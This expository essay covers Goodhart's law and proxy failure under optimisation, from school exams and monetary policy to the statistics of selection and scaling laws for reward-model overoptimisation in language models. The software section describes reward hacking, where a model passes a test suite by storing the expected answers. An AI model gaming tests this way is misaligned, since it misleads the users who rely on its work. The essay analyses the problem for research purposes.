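# When checkable proxies stay informative under optimisation, and how proxy failures are catalogued

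## What a proxy is, and what it means for one to stay informative

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of something they want but cannot measure directly. Governments judge hospitals by waiting times and police forces by the share of crimes they solve. AI developers train models to write software by rewarding them when the program passes a set of tests. People use proxies because they are easy to measure and most of them track the thing of interest when they are chosen. But when effort goes into raising the score itself, the score can rise while the thing it stood for stays the same or gets worse. This tendency is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Its effect varies between proxies. Some survive heavy optimisation, some lose their value almost at once, and many keep one kind of value while losing another.

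### A school and its exam results

Suppose an education authority wants pupils to be good at mathematics, and judges its schools by their average mark in a yearly exam. The goal, G, is what pupils can do with mathematics, including on problems that no exam has ever put to them. The proxy, M, is the average mark. Whatever part of the mark does not come from mathematical ability is the discrepancy, D:

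M = G + D

G must be on the same scale as the exam for the sum to make sense, so it stands for the mark that ability alone would earn. Part of D is luck, such as a topic that happened to come up in class the week before. Part comes from the exam's design, which may favour fast readers. Another part appears only once a school sets out to produce it, for instance by rehearsing the exact format of the questions. The psychologist Donald Campbell made the general point about social statistics in *Reforms as Experiments* (1969), writing that all measures "include irrelevant components that may produce apparent effects". The equation is true by definition, since D is whatever is left over, so what matters is how D changes when someone tries to raise M.

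That push is optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly outcomes are selected or produced for a high score. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) traces the resulting failures to four causes and models pressure as a cut-off. A regulator cannot observe G, so it allows only those states of the world in which M reaches some threshold c. Our authority would be applying a cut-off if it closed every school with an average below 60, and raising the threshold to 70 would increase the pressure. This selects among schools as they already are, with whatever discrepancy they already have. If the authority also paid bonuses for high marks, schools would have a reason to change what they do. Some of those changes would be gaming, which means raising the score in ways that do not advance the goal.

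### Informative and useful are different properties

People who ask whether a proxy "still works" under pressure may be asking whether it is informative or whether it is useful. It is informative if differences in score still predict differences in the goal among the cases that the pressure has produced. It is useful if pushing the score up still raises the goal on average. Invented figures for three schools show how much the two answers can differ.

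| School | Before any bonus | Schools add lessons and exam drill | Drill replaces lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | ability 50, mark 52 | ability 58, mark 80 | ability 45, mark 62 |
| B | ability 60, mark 60 | ability 66, mark 82 | ability 55, mark 70 |
| C | ability 70, mark 68 | ability 71, mark 78 | ability 65, mark 78 |
| Average | ability 60, mark 60 | ability 65, mark 80 | ability 55, mark 70 |

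Where schools added both lessons and drill, average ability rose by five points, so the bonus did some good. But the exam stopped being informative, because the weakest school drilled hardest and the best school now has the lowest mark. Where drill replaced lessons, ability fell in every school, so the bonus did harm. Every school gave up the same amount of teaching, though, so the marks still rank the schools correctly and the exam stayed informative. An authority that looks only at marks sees improvement in both cases. To tell them apart, it needs a held-out measure, which is a second measure of the goal that nobody rewards, such as a different, no-stakes exam given to a sample of pupils.

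Manheim and Garrabrant give an example close to the useful-but-uninformative case. Students' scores on two tests are correlated, partly because some students are better at taking tests in general. If a teacher then trains every student in test-taking, the correlation will probably fall, because this shared cause of both scores no longer varies much, but the students are not necessarily worse off. Manheim and Garrabrant also warn that an extreme intervention can achieve less than a moderate one, so a proxy may be useful only up to a point.

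Which property matters depends on the decision. Someone who wants to find the best school and copy its methods needs the exam to be informative among the top scorers, because they will be choosing from those schools. A strong correlation across all schools does not guarantee this, since an exam may separate terrible schools from decent ones very well and still be worthless for telling the best from the merely good. A minister deciding whether to keep the bonus scheme needs to know whether it is causing children to learn more mathematics, more than they need a correct ranking.

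### The same structure in an AI model that writes software

The same terms apply when an AI model takes the place of the school and a test suite takes the place of the exam. A test suite is a collection of small programs that run the model's code on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the right answers. The goal is software that does what the user wanted on every input it receives. The proxy is the share of tests that the code passes. The discrepancy is any passing that does not come from correct code. For example, a program can pass because it contains a list of the tested inputs and their expected answers.

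The pressure here comes from reinforcement learning. A model's behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. During training the model receives a task and writes several attempts at it, and a scoring program gives each attempt a score M. The training procedure then changes the weights a little, so that attempts which scored above the average become more likely next time and those below it less likely. It repeats this over a great many tasks. In symbols, if p(a) is the probability that the model writes attempt a, and b is the average score, each step moves the weights along the average of

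(M(a) − b) × ∇ log p(a)

where ∇ log p(a) is the direction of change in the weights that makes attempt a more probable. G appears nowhere in the expression. Suppose two of eight attempts pass every test, one because it solves the problem and one because it stores the expected answers. Both have the same M, so the scoring gives neither an advantage over the other. The method does need something to work on: an attempt of a given kind has to turn up now and then before training can make it common.

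A verifiable reward is a training score that a program computes from test results or a known answer. A reward model is a second model that has learned to predict human judgements and supplies the score in their place. The questions from the school example apply to both. Training on test suites may make a model a far better programmer, which makes the tests useful. But once nearly all its programs pass every test, the pass rate can no longer distinguish the sound programs from the faulty ones.

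### What a check establishes

A proxy is checkable when a fixed procedure can establish its value with little effort. Examples include a score marked against an exam key, the results of a test suite, and the output of a proof checker, a program that verifies each logical step of a mathematical proof. Checkable proxies are attractive because nobody has to trust the examiner's judgement or the word of the person being examined. But a reliable check only removes errors in measuring the proxy. If a pupil has memorised the answer to an exam question, a marker who makes no mistakes will still award the point, even if the pupil doesn't understand the material.

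An American experiment in paying for school results is an extreme example of the gap. In Texarkana, contractors used teaching machines and individual instruction to teach children who had fallen behind, and their pay depended on each pupil's gain in test scores. Campbell's *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) reports that the contractors were teaching the answers to specific items on the final test. It took an outside evaluator to discover this. The contractors replied that the agreed goal had been to improve scores on that one test, in effect claiming that M was the goal all along and that D did not exist. Most people who heard this defence thought it scandalous. The problem could have arisen even if every test was marked correctly.

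Proxies vary a great deal in how well a check of M serves as a check of G. A proof checker does well. If the goal is a valid proof of a precisely written statement, passing the check is very nearly the same as reaching the goal, and the main remaining question is whether the statement means what the mathematician intended. A test suite covers only a few of a possibly infinite number of inputs. An exam also covers only a sample of its subject, and pupils and teachers can often guess what that sample will be. All three are about equally easy to check, so we can infer little from how easy a proxy is to check about how far it falls short of the goal.

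### Four statements of the problem

Several people noticed the weakness of proxies at about the same time, and later writers tend to conflate their claims. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, says Campbell and Goodhart discovered it independently, Campbell first.

Campbell wanted governments to run social programmes as experiments, and so worried about the statistics that would be used to judge them. In 1969 Campbell warned that relying on social indicators would tend to "make the indicators themselves the goal of social action". For example, a change in German divorce law in 1900 shifted the divorce rate, but Campbell thought that marital harmony was unlikely to have improved and that the rate had become a worse indicator of discord. *Methods for the Experimenting Society*, a 1971 paper later published as Campbell (1991), adds that the more a measure counts in government decisions,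 the more safeguards against bias it needs.

What is now called Campbell's law comes from the 1976 paper, a version of which Campbell had presented in Hungary in May 1974. Campbell states two "pessimistic laws" there. The more a society uses a quantitative indicator for decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator, and the more apt the indicator will be to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The first law concerns what we can still learn from the measure and the second concerns damage to the thing measured, which is roughly the division between informative and useful. Both are matters of degree. Campbell admits that the evidence is mostly anecdotal, and says the census and the cost-of-living index seem relatively immune. In Chicago, people distrusted the vote count despite its elaborate safeguards but trusted the census, which had few.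 Campbell thought they were right, because votes had long decided who got jobs and money, while hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions.

Goodhart's remark had a narrower origin. In 1970 Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, helped estimate how much money people and firms in Britain would hold at given levels of income and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, and the Bank used it as one argument for lifting direct controls on lending in 1971. Goodhart recounts in the memoir *Whither Now?* (1997) that broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits, then grew far faster than the equation predicted, and the relationship broke down within a couple of years. The equation for a narrower measure of money continued to fit the data. Similar relationships broke down in most developed countries, and the worst breakdown was almost always in whichever measure the central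 bank had chosen as its main indicator.

At a conference in Sydney in 1975 Goodhart turned this into a law: any statistical regularity that someone has observed "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart's own encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (reposted in 2018), describes it as a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation. The version in *Whither Now?* drops the "tend to". The British case also fits the modern reading, in which people game a target, less well than its fame suggests. Goodhart attributes much of the breakdown to the 1971 reform itself, which changed banks' behaviour by encouraging them to compete for deposits with better interest rates. The way the measure was chosen may also have contributed. Central banks had picked the one with the most stable record, and the best record among several is likely to owe something to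 luck, so some loss of stability was to be expected anyway.

The American economist Robert Lucas supplied the theory that Goodhart's remark lacked. Economists of the time described the economy with equations of the form

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t))

where y is the state of the economy, x stands for policy and other outside influences, ε for random shocks, and θ for numbers estimated from past data. To compare policies, they fed different values of x into the equation and held θ fixed. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), objected that θ summarises the decisions of people who look ahead. Their decisions depend on what they expect, and if their expectations respond to policy, a new policy will change θ. An equation can therefore forecast well for as long as policy carries on as before and still be no guide to what a different policy would do. Lucas's target was the supposed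 choice between inflation and unemployment, which economists had read off the historical record. For the education authority the moral is that years of close agreement between marks and ability, collected while nothing hung on the marks, are weak evidence about what will happen after the bonus arrives.

Goodhart thinks his law contains the core of Lucas's critique but goes further, because authorities who set a target also want to be seen to meet it, and may overlook manipulation of the figures. Lucas's critique applies whenever people adjust to the rules they live under, even if there is no target and no one is dishonest.

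The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the sentence that most people quote as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a ...". It appears in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities, and adapts a phrase Keith Hoskin had used the year before. This version leaves out monetary policy, Goodhart's qualifier "tend to", and Campbell's point that the effect is a matter of degree. In her next sentence, which is less famous but more exact, Strathern argues that the more everyone expects a student to get a 2.1, the second-highest class of British degree, the worse that result becomes at telling one student from another. This is a claim about whether the measure is informative, and it would hold even if every one of those students had learned more than their predecessors did.

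## Choosing the highest score when the proxy contains error

An education authority that wants to copy its best school will probably choose the one with the highest average mark, the largest M = G + D. Even if no school knows about the plan, so that none drills for the exam or changes anything else, the chosen school will tend to be worse than its mark suggests. A school can top the list by being good, lucky or both, and the authority sees only the total. How much worse the school is, and whether choosing from a longer list would help, depends mostly on how often very large errors occur.

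### When ability and error are both normal

The simplest case has G and D independent, so that a school's ability tells us nothing about its luck, and has both follow normal distributions. It helps to measure everything as a distance from the average, which gives both a mean of zero. A score of m can come from any ability g, provided the discrepancy supplies the rest, m − g. The probability density of that combination is proportional to

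exp(−g² / 2Var(G)) × exp(−(m − g)² / 2Var(D))

Completing the square in g turns the product into another bell curve, whose centre is the expected ability:

E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(D))

The fraction is the share of the variance in scores that comes from ability. When G and D have equal variances, it is one half, because there is no reason to credit more of the total to one than to the other.

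If Var(G) and Var(D) are both 1, the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.5, so the highest-scoring of 100 schools has a score of about 3.5 and an expected ability of about 1.8. The highest-scoring of 10,000 has a score of about 5.4 and an expected ability of about 2.7. The winner's expected ability is only half its score, but it is still higher when the list is longer. *Sampling with Costs* (2015) finds that, compared with perfect measurement, normal error multiplies the gain from selection by √(Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(D))), here 0.71. With perfect measurement, the best of 100 schools would have an expected ability of 2.5 instead of 1.8. The proportion lost is the same for a list of any length.

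Further gains do require much longer lists. Going from 100 schools to 10,000 adds less than one standard deviation to the winner's expected ability, and finding a winner with an expected ability of 5 would take a list of about a trillion schools.

### The optimizer's curse

Someone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate will, on average, get less than that estimate, even if every estimate was unbiased before the choice. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, from *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006). In the paper's simplest example, three options are all worth zero and each estimate has an error with standard deviation 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, which is entirely error.

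The expected disappointment from choosing the highest estimate shrinks as the options' true values move apart, though more slowly than the original paper reported. *Correction to 'The Optimizer's Curse'* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) corrects the figure for a separation of 1 from 0.22 to 0.54. At that separation the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time, so a choice can usually be right and still come with an inflated estimate. The statistician Andrew Gelman also stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse is an overly optimistic estimate, and that choosing the highest estimate need not be a bad decision.

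Auctions have a version of this problem called the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates an item tends to win it. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) repeats figures from an earlier review. In a 1969 sale of Alaskan oil leases, the winning bids totalled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. In classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, the average winning bid was $10.01. Groups of six or seven bidders lost money, while groups of three or four made a profit, as we would expect, since the largest of seven errors tends to exceed the largest of three. But bidders also adjust to each other, so selection alone may not explain the size of these effects.

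One remedy is to shrink every score towards the average by the fraction in the formula above. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) simulated 10,000 experiments and kept those whose estimated effect passed a threshold. The raw estimates for the kept experiments were too high, while the shrunken estimates were right on average whatever the threshold. But the simulation gave the shrinkage method the correct distribution of true effects, whereas a real authority would have to estimate Var(G) and Var(D).

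If every school's error has the same variance, shrinking the scores corrects the expected abilities without changing the ranking. If the variances differ, shrinking can change the ranking too. Suppose Var(G) is 1, and a small school's average, which rests on few pupils, has an error variance of 3, while a large school's has 1/3. A small school scoring 2 then has an expected ability of 0.5, and a large school scoring 1 has an expected ability of 0.75. An authority that ranks by raw marks would therefore visit the small school when it should visit the large one. For the same reason, *Decision System Engineering* finds that a cut-off on raw scores admits too many members of the noisier group, and worse ones.

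Reducing the error also helps if the authority always selects the same share of schools. Lu and Smits (2026) prove in *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection* that scaling down the error then cannot lower the share of selected cases above any given standard of quality, even if error and true value are related. With a fixed pass mark and independent normal errors, however, more noise can raise the average quality of those who pass, provided that an exact measurement would have passed more than about 80% of candidates. The noise fails many who would only just have passed, which raises the average of the rest even though the decisions as a whole are worse. The average quality of those who pass is therefore a poor guide to whether a measure has improved.

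### Why the correlation vanishes at the top

In the normal case, selecting on M is useful at any level of pressure, but M becomes steadily less informative among the selected cases as the pressure increases. With both variances still at 1, each school's ability G equals half its score M plus a remainder R, which has a variance of one half and is independent of M. Across all schools, the scores vary widely and the correlation between M and G is 0.71.

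If we keep only the schools above some high cut-off m, most of them score just above it, because a normal distribution falls steeply in its tail. The standard deviation of their scores is only about 2/m, while R varies as much as before. Nearly all the differences in ability among these schools therefore come from R, which is independent of the score. The correlation between score and ability is about 0.30 in the top 1% and 0.22 in the top one in 10,000. For very high cut-offs it is approximately 1.41/m, so it approaches zero as m rises. Expected ability is at least m/2, so it grows without limit. A very high score is good evidence that a school is far above average, but almost no evidence of how it ranks among other schools with very high scores.

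### When large errors are common

A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values are far more common than under a normal distribution. A standard normal variable exceeds 5 about 3 times in 10 million. If the discrepancy instead exceeds x with probability 1/x², for any x above 1, it has a 4% chance of exceeding 5 and a 1% chance of exceeding 10.

If ability is still normally distributed, a school's score above 10 is almost surely due to error. The chance of an error above 10 is one in a hundred, whereas the chance of an ability around 9, which could produce that score with an ordinary error, is about one in ten billion billion.

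When D follows the power law, a high score also gives us almost no information about the school. Seeing a score of m multiplies the odds that ability is 1 rather than 0 by the density of D at m − 1 divided by its density at m. If D is normal and m is 5, the odds go up about ninetyfold. If D follows the power law and m is 100, they go up by only 3%, because an error of 99 is about as likely as an error of 100. The table gives the median top score and the winner's expected ability for lists of different lengths.

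| Schools on the list | Normal error: top score | Normal error: ability | Power-law error: top score | Power-law error: ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 12 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 120 | 0.03 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.8 | 3.4 | 1,200 | 0.003 |

A list of one school gives an expected ability of zero, so under the power law the best list is short but longer than one school. *Extensions of stability selection using subsamples of observations and covariates* (2014) found the same pattern in a simulation where one candidate in ten had a true score of 2 and the others had zero. Under heavy-tailed noise, the chance that the top-scoring candidate had a true score of zero fell at first as the list grew, and then rose. Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, conclude that "you shouldn't optimize too hard" when errors are independent and heavy-tailed, but that independent,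 light-tailed errors don't require this restraint.

Stricter selection can lower the quality of what is selected, even when errors are small and bounded. Lagziel and Lehrer (2019), in *A Bias of Screening*, imagine a journal whose submissions are 10% C+, 40% B−, 40% B+ and 10% A− in true quality. Referees grade 80% of papers correctly and place the rest two grades too high or too low, with equal probability. If the editor accepts only papers graded A or above, which is 5% of submissions, four out of five are really B+ papers graded too high. If the editor also accepts papers graded A−, acceptances rise to 13% of submissions, and nine in thirteen are true A− papers. The looser standard therefore accepts more papers and raises their average quality. Heinsalu (2019), in *Reversals of signal-posterior monotonicity imply a bias of screening*, shows that this happens systematically if quality has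 an upper limit and the error has a thicker tail than an exponential distribution. Under those conditions, expected quality falls as the score rises above a certain point.

In all these cases, as long as D is independent of G, using a cut-off is no worse on average than choosing schools at random. A better school needs less luck to clear a given cut-off, so it is never less likely to clear it, and the schools that pass are on average at least as good as the whole population. Independent error can still remove the benefit of selecting, or make a strict cut-off worse than a moderate one.

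### What the theorems establish

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calculates the correlation between the proxy score M and the goal G among the top fraction α of scores, as α shrinks to zero. It does this for several pairs of distributions of G and the error D, mostly with the two independent. If both are normal, the correlation goes to zero, but extremely slowly. If the goal is bounded and the error exponential, the correlation becomes exactly zero once α is small enough, and the expected goal stops changing. Power-law error is worse for a bounded goal, because the expected goal rises and then falls back to the population average, and the correlation turns negative. If both follow power laws, the correlation tends to 1 when the goal has the thicker tail and becomes negative when the error does.

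The correlation is negative because weaker schools need larger errors to pass. A school with ability g passes a cut-off m only if its error is at least m − g. When a power-law error exceeds a given level, it tends to do so by an amount proportional to that level. The weakest schools that pass therefore tend to pass by the widest margin.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also offer a rule of thumb. If ρ is the correlation across the whole population, selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counter-productive. For a correlation of 0.99, that fraction is the top 14%. This warning is far too general, since it rests on their case of a bounded goal with power-law error. At the same correlation, their formula for normal distributions gives a limit of about one in fifty billion, and an example they plot where both distributions are power laws has a limit of about one in four million. The correlation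 alone therefore does not tell us how hard we can safely select.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption of independence and distinguishes four outcomes as the cut-off m rises towards the highest possible score.

| Outcome | Correlation of G and M, given M > m | Expected goal, given M > m |
|---|---|---|
| None | Above zero for every m beyond some point | Tends to the maximum of G |
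| Benign | Tends to zero | Tends to the maximum of G |
| Weak | No condition | Stays below some level l, itself below the maximum of G, for every m beyond some point |
| Strong | No condition | Tends to the minimum of G |

"Benign" is the normal case, where the proxy stays useful but stops being informative. The definitions overlap. In the normal case the correlation is positive at every finite cut-off but tends to zero, so it counts as both "none" and "benign", and every strong case also counts as weak. The definitions make most sense if "none" requires the correlation to stay bounded away from zero and "weak" covers a goal that levels off above its minimum. "Strong" has also changed meaning. El-Mhamdi and Hoang used it in 2024 for a negative correlation among top scores, which made a bounded goal with power-law error strong. Under the 2025 definitions that case is weak, because the expected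 goal falls back only to the average.

### When the error depends on the goal

Error and ability may well be related even if nobody is gaming. Weak teachers might stick closely to the exam syllabus because they find it easier, for example, and their pupils' marks would then overstate their ability by more. If G and D are jointly normal with covariance c, Majka and El-Mhamdi show that for high cut-offs

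E[G | M > m] ≈ m × (Var(G) + c) / (Var(G) + Var(D) + 2c)

They assume that Var(G) is larger than Var(D), which keeps the numerator positive and the outcome benign. Without that assumption, the sign can change. Suppose Var(G) is 1 and Var(D) is 4. With no covariance (c = 0), the fraction is 0.2, so selection does some good. At c = −1 it is zero and the proxy is useless. At c = −1.5 it is −0.25, and the authority gets worse schools as it selects harder. This kind of harm would at least be easy to notice, because M and G are then negatively correlated across the population.

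In Majka and El-Mhamdi's heavy-tailed example, the goal is never negative and has an average of 1. In one version, a case with goal g has a discrepancy above x with probability exp(−g(x² − 1)), for x above 1. Averaged over all cases, this gives the same 1/x² tail used earlier. If the discrepancy were independent of the goal, cases with a discrepancy above 10 would still have an average goal of 1. Here their average is 0.01, because only cases with a goal close to zero have any real chance of such a large error. As the cut-off rises, the expected goal falls towards zero, its minimum. A thinner tail lowers the average further. If the overall tail is 1/x³, the average goal among cases with a discrepancy above 10 is 0.001. So when error depends on the goal, the thickness of its tail doesn't reliably indicate how dangerous the error is.

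El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the expected value of the goal goes to minus infinity. The discrepancy between the proxy and the goal has mean zero and the same variance at every level of the goal, but its tail is thicker where the goal is worse. Checking the mean and variance of the proxy's error at each level would therefore not reveal the problem.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose users come to like whatever it shows them. The proxy underestimated this effect but was otherwise accurate. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the proxy and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The best candidate scored 56,539 on the goal, while the one with the highest proxy score scored 986 on the goal. They call the example suggestive, but not compelling evidence about real systems, which seems right for a model this simple.

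### How far the assumptions hold

The theorems describe what happens as the cut-off rises without limit, but real selection is finite. An authority with 500 schools cannot be more selective than one in 500, and at that level a proxy that would eventually fail may still work well. Finite calculations like those in the tables are needed to show whether real selection is likely to reach the point where the theorems' conclusions hold.

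The population also has to stay fixed. It does when someone picks from a finished list, or has an AI model write a hundred answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. It does not under a bonus scheme or reinforcement learning, where the distribution of D can shift as the pressure rises, so its initial shape may be a poor guide. Heavy tails can still matter during training, as *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows for one common method.

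The tails are also hard to measure. A sample of 10,000 cases contains hardly any information about one-in-a-million events, and we observe M without seeing how it divides into G and D. If G and D are independent, their sum M has a tail at least as heavy as either part's, so a light-tailed M rules out heavy-tailed error, but this inference fails if they are dependent. For example, a program that passes every test but deletes the user's files has an ordinary top score and a terrible G, so D must be enormous. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that this pattern may be what happens in practice, with a proxy that looks light-tailed and a goal that has a long tail of bad outcomes. A held-out measure can reveal such cases only at scores already reached, and only if they are common enough to appear in a sample.

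### An argument for limiting optimisation

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues for a principled limit on optimisation, either by stopping training early or by restricting what the model can represent. Developers of general-purpose AI cannot write down everything they want, the paper argues, and training never satisfies even the written objective exactly, so some discrepancy from the goal is inevitable. Whether more optimisation then helps or harms depends on the tails of the distributions of the goal and the discrepancy. Nobody can work out those tails for a goal that nobody can formalise, so nobody can say in advance where the harm begins. The paper considers the strong outcome a "plausible default".

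Maier and colleagues' premise about ignorance is sound, but their step from there to a default is weaker. Not knowing whether a tail is heavy is no reason to think that it is. They do give a reason, that the discrepancy can grow along any of the many dimensions the proxy leaves out, but they don't show that it grows that way in any actual system. They concede that their theorems cover only particular families of distributions, but they also overstate the results. They write that avoiding the strong outcome requires the discrepancy to have a thinner tail than the goal, yet two normal distributions with equal variances also avoid it, as does an exponentially distributed discrepancy with a bounded goal. When G and D are independent, the expected goal cannot fall below the population average. Their best reply is probably that independence is implausible for AI systems, and the worst cases do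 involve dependence.

Under the proposed remedy, nobody can be sure that a given limit is safe without knowing where harm begins. A developer could instead track a held-out measure during training and stop when it declines, which requires no advance knowledge of the tails. That works only if the decline is visible and reversible, and Maier and colleagues expect that loss of control over a capable system would be neither predictable in its timing nor reversible. The disagreement is therefore about how failure happens, which theorems about tails can't settle.

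*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that the causes of failure Manheim and Garrabrant describe do not imply that every proxy turns harmful, and that a proxy needs validation under the pressure it will face. A different model in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives some support to the idea of a limit. In that model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy causes catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. But however little information is available, some proxy improves on present performance if the agent's capabilities are sufficiently constrained. The paper calls this "Goldilocks' law". The law guarantees that a suitable proxy and constraint exist, but it does not specify how tight the constraint should be for a proxy a developer already has.

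## How much optimisation a learned reward withstands, and how to limit it

A developer who wants to stop before optimisation does harm needs a unit for measuring it and an estimate of how much of it a given reward model can withstand. Since 2022, researchers have fitted curves that relate the two for language models. They have also proposed several ways to limit optimisation, which differ mainly in how they treat behaviour that was very rare before training.

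### Measuring pressure on a language model

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to get higher scores from a language model. The model writes n answers to a question, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. The language model's weights stay the same, and a larger n means more optimisation pressure.

Reinforcement learning changes the weights and has no n. To cover both methods, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new behaviour has moved from the starting model's:

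KL = average of log(new probability of an answer / old probability of that answer)

The average is over the new model's answers. Suppose the starting model answers a question "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, and after training it says "yes" 90% of the time. The divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or 0.37. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the new model always gives an answer that the starting model gave once in a million times, the divergence is 13.8 nats.

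For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on n. If we rank the starting model's answers by score from 0 to 1, an answer at rank u becomes n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before, because the other n − 1 answers must all rank below it. Averaging the logarithm of that ratio gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

which is 1.4 nats for 10 answers, 3.6 for 100 and 5.9 for 1,000.

### The 2022 curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI made the first careful measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have been very expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, on this "gold" model's comparisons of pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded how the gold score changed.

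The gold score first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and the starting model's score set to zero, these curves fitted the results:

Best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. Roughly, α is the initial rate of gain and β is how quickly overoptimisation reduces it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β, so the entire gain is lost at four times the KL divergence of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data on up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

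β fell roughly with the logarithm of the proxy model's size, so larger proxies withstood more optimisation. More training data also helped, although proxies of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Enlarging the language model from 1.2 to 6 billion weights barely changed the divergence at which the gold score peaked.

If the proxy's errors had been normally distributed and independent of quality, the gold score would have kept rising with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mostly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

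Their results also show that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a budget of 10 nats does not represent the same amount of optimisation in both methods. KL divergence can also increase without affecting either score, and a small, well-aimed shift can change a model's behaviour greatly.

The gold model was itself a proxy, as one published example shows. The question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The language model's best answer out of 10 was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Its best out of 30,000 was a description of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. The curves therefore measure how far one reward model departs from another, and leave out any gap between the gold model and people's judgments.

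### How much feedback buys how much pressure

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. If M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K is the KL divergence allowed, the achievable gain in the gold score grows in proportion to

√(min(log M, K))

The proof combines two upper bounds on the gain in average gold score. Suppose the gold scores of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Moving K nats from a model whose answers are independent of the scores can then raise the average by at most σ√(2K). The second bound comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the data don't distinguish any other answer from the average. The gain is therefore at most about the maximum of 2M normal draws, or of fewer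 draws if only some of the answers suit the question, and that maximum grows like √(log M). The smaller bound limits the gain, and Aouad and colleagues construct a set of comparisons that comes within a constant factor of that limit.

The law implies steeply diminishing returns from more data. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only 40%. Ten times as much data justifies about 2.3 more nats of divergence.

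Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion weights to judge pairs of answers to 1,000 questions, and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on between 600 and 300,000 of its verdicts. They then found each proxy's peak gold score over best-of-n runs with up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. But a line in log M explained 99.0%, and fitted slightly better than √(log M) when the verdicts contained noise. The two are hard to tell apart because √(log M) is nearly a straight line in log M over this range. The evidence for some form of logarithmic growth is strong, but the evidence for the square root is weaker and comes mainly from the two larger proxies with noiseless verdicts.

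The 2022 curves follow a single proxy as optimisation pressure rises, including the decline. The 2026 law instead gives the best result that a given amount of feedback can support, and in its theory the gain levels off and never falls. The gain doesn't fall because the proxy in the proof is the best possible estimate given the data, so the answers it selects have the same average proxy score and gold score. A trained reward model lacks this property, so the gold score can fall, as Gao and colleagues saw.

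A developer also cannot calculate an optimisation budget directly from the formula. An experiment with at most 8,192 answers allows about 8 nats of optimisation. If the short form of the law were exact, the gains would stop at about 3,000 comparisons, where log M is also 8, but the peaks fitted a rising line up to 300,000. The constants it omits, such as the share of answers relevant to a question, evidently matter. Aouad and colleagues used the gold model to locate each peak, and they have not yet tested the law with human judges or reinforcement learning.

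### Penalising distance from the starting model

The usual safeguard in reinforcement learning from human judgements is a KL penalty. Training maximises

average proxy score − λ × KL

where a larger λ keeps the model closer to its starting point. The idea is that the reward model is most accurate on answers like those it learned from. In the 2022 experiments the penalty acted like stopping early, because the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved, with or without a penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to their training settings.

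Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty can work. If the goal and the discrepancy are independent and both have light tails, and the goal has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty raises the expected goal without limit. They also prove that the penalty can fail completely, an outcome they call catastrophic Goodhart. If the discrepancy has a heavy tail, some models have a very high average proxy score and almost no KL divergence, but no improvement in the goal.

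If the discrepancy exceeds x with probability 1/x², as in the earlier school example, a model can keep nearly all its behaviour unchanged while making a few extremely overrated answers more common.

| | Moderate version | Extreme version |
|---|---|---|
| Discrepancy of the favoured answers | above 1,000 | above 1,000,000 |
| Their probability before | 1 in a million | 1 in a trillion |
| Their probability after | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
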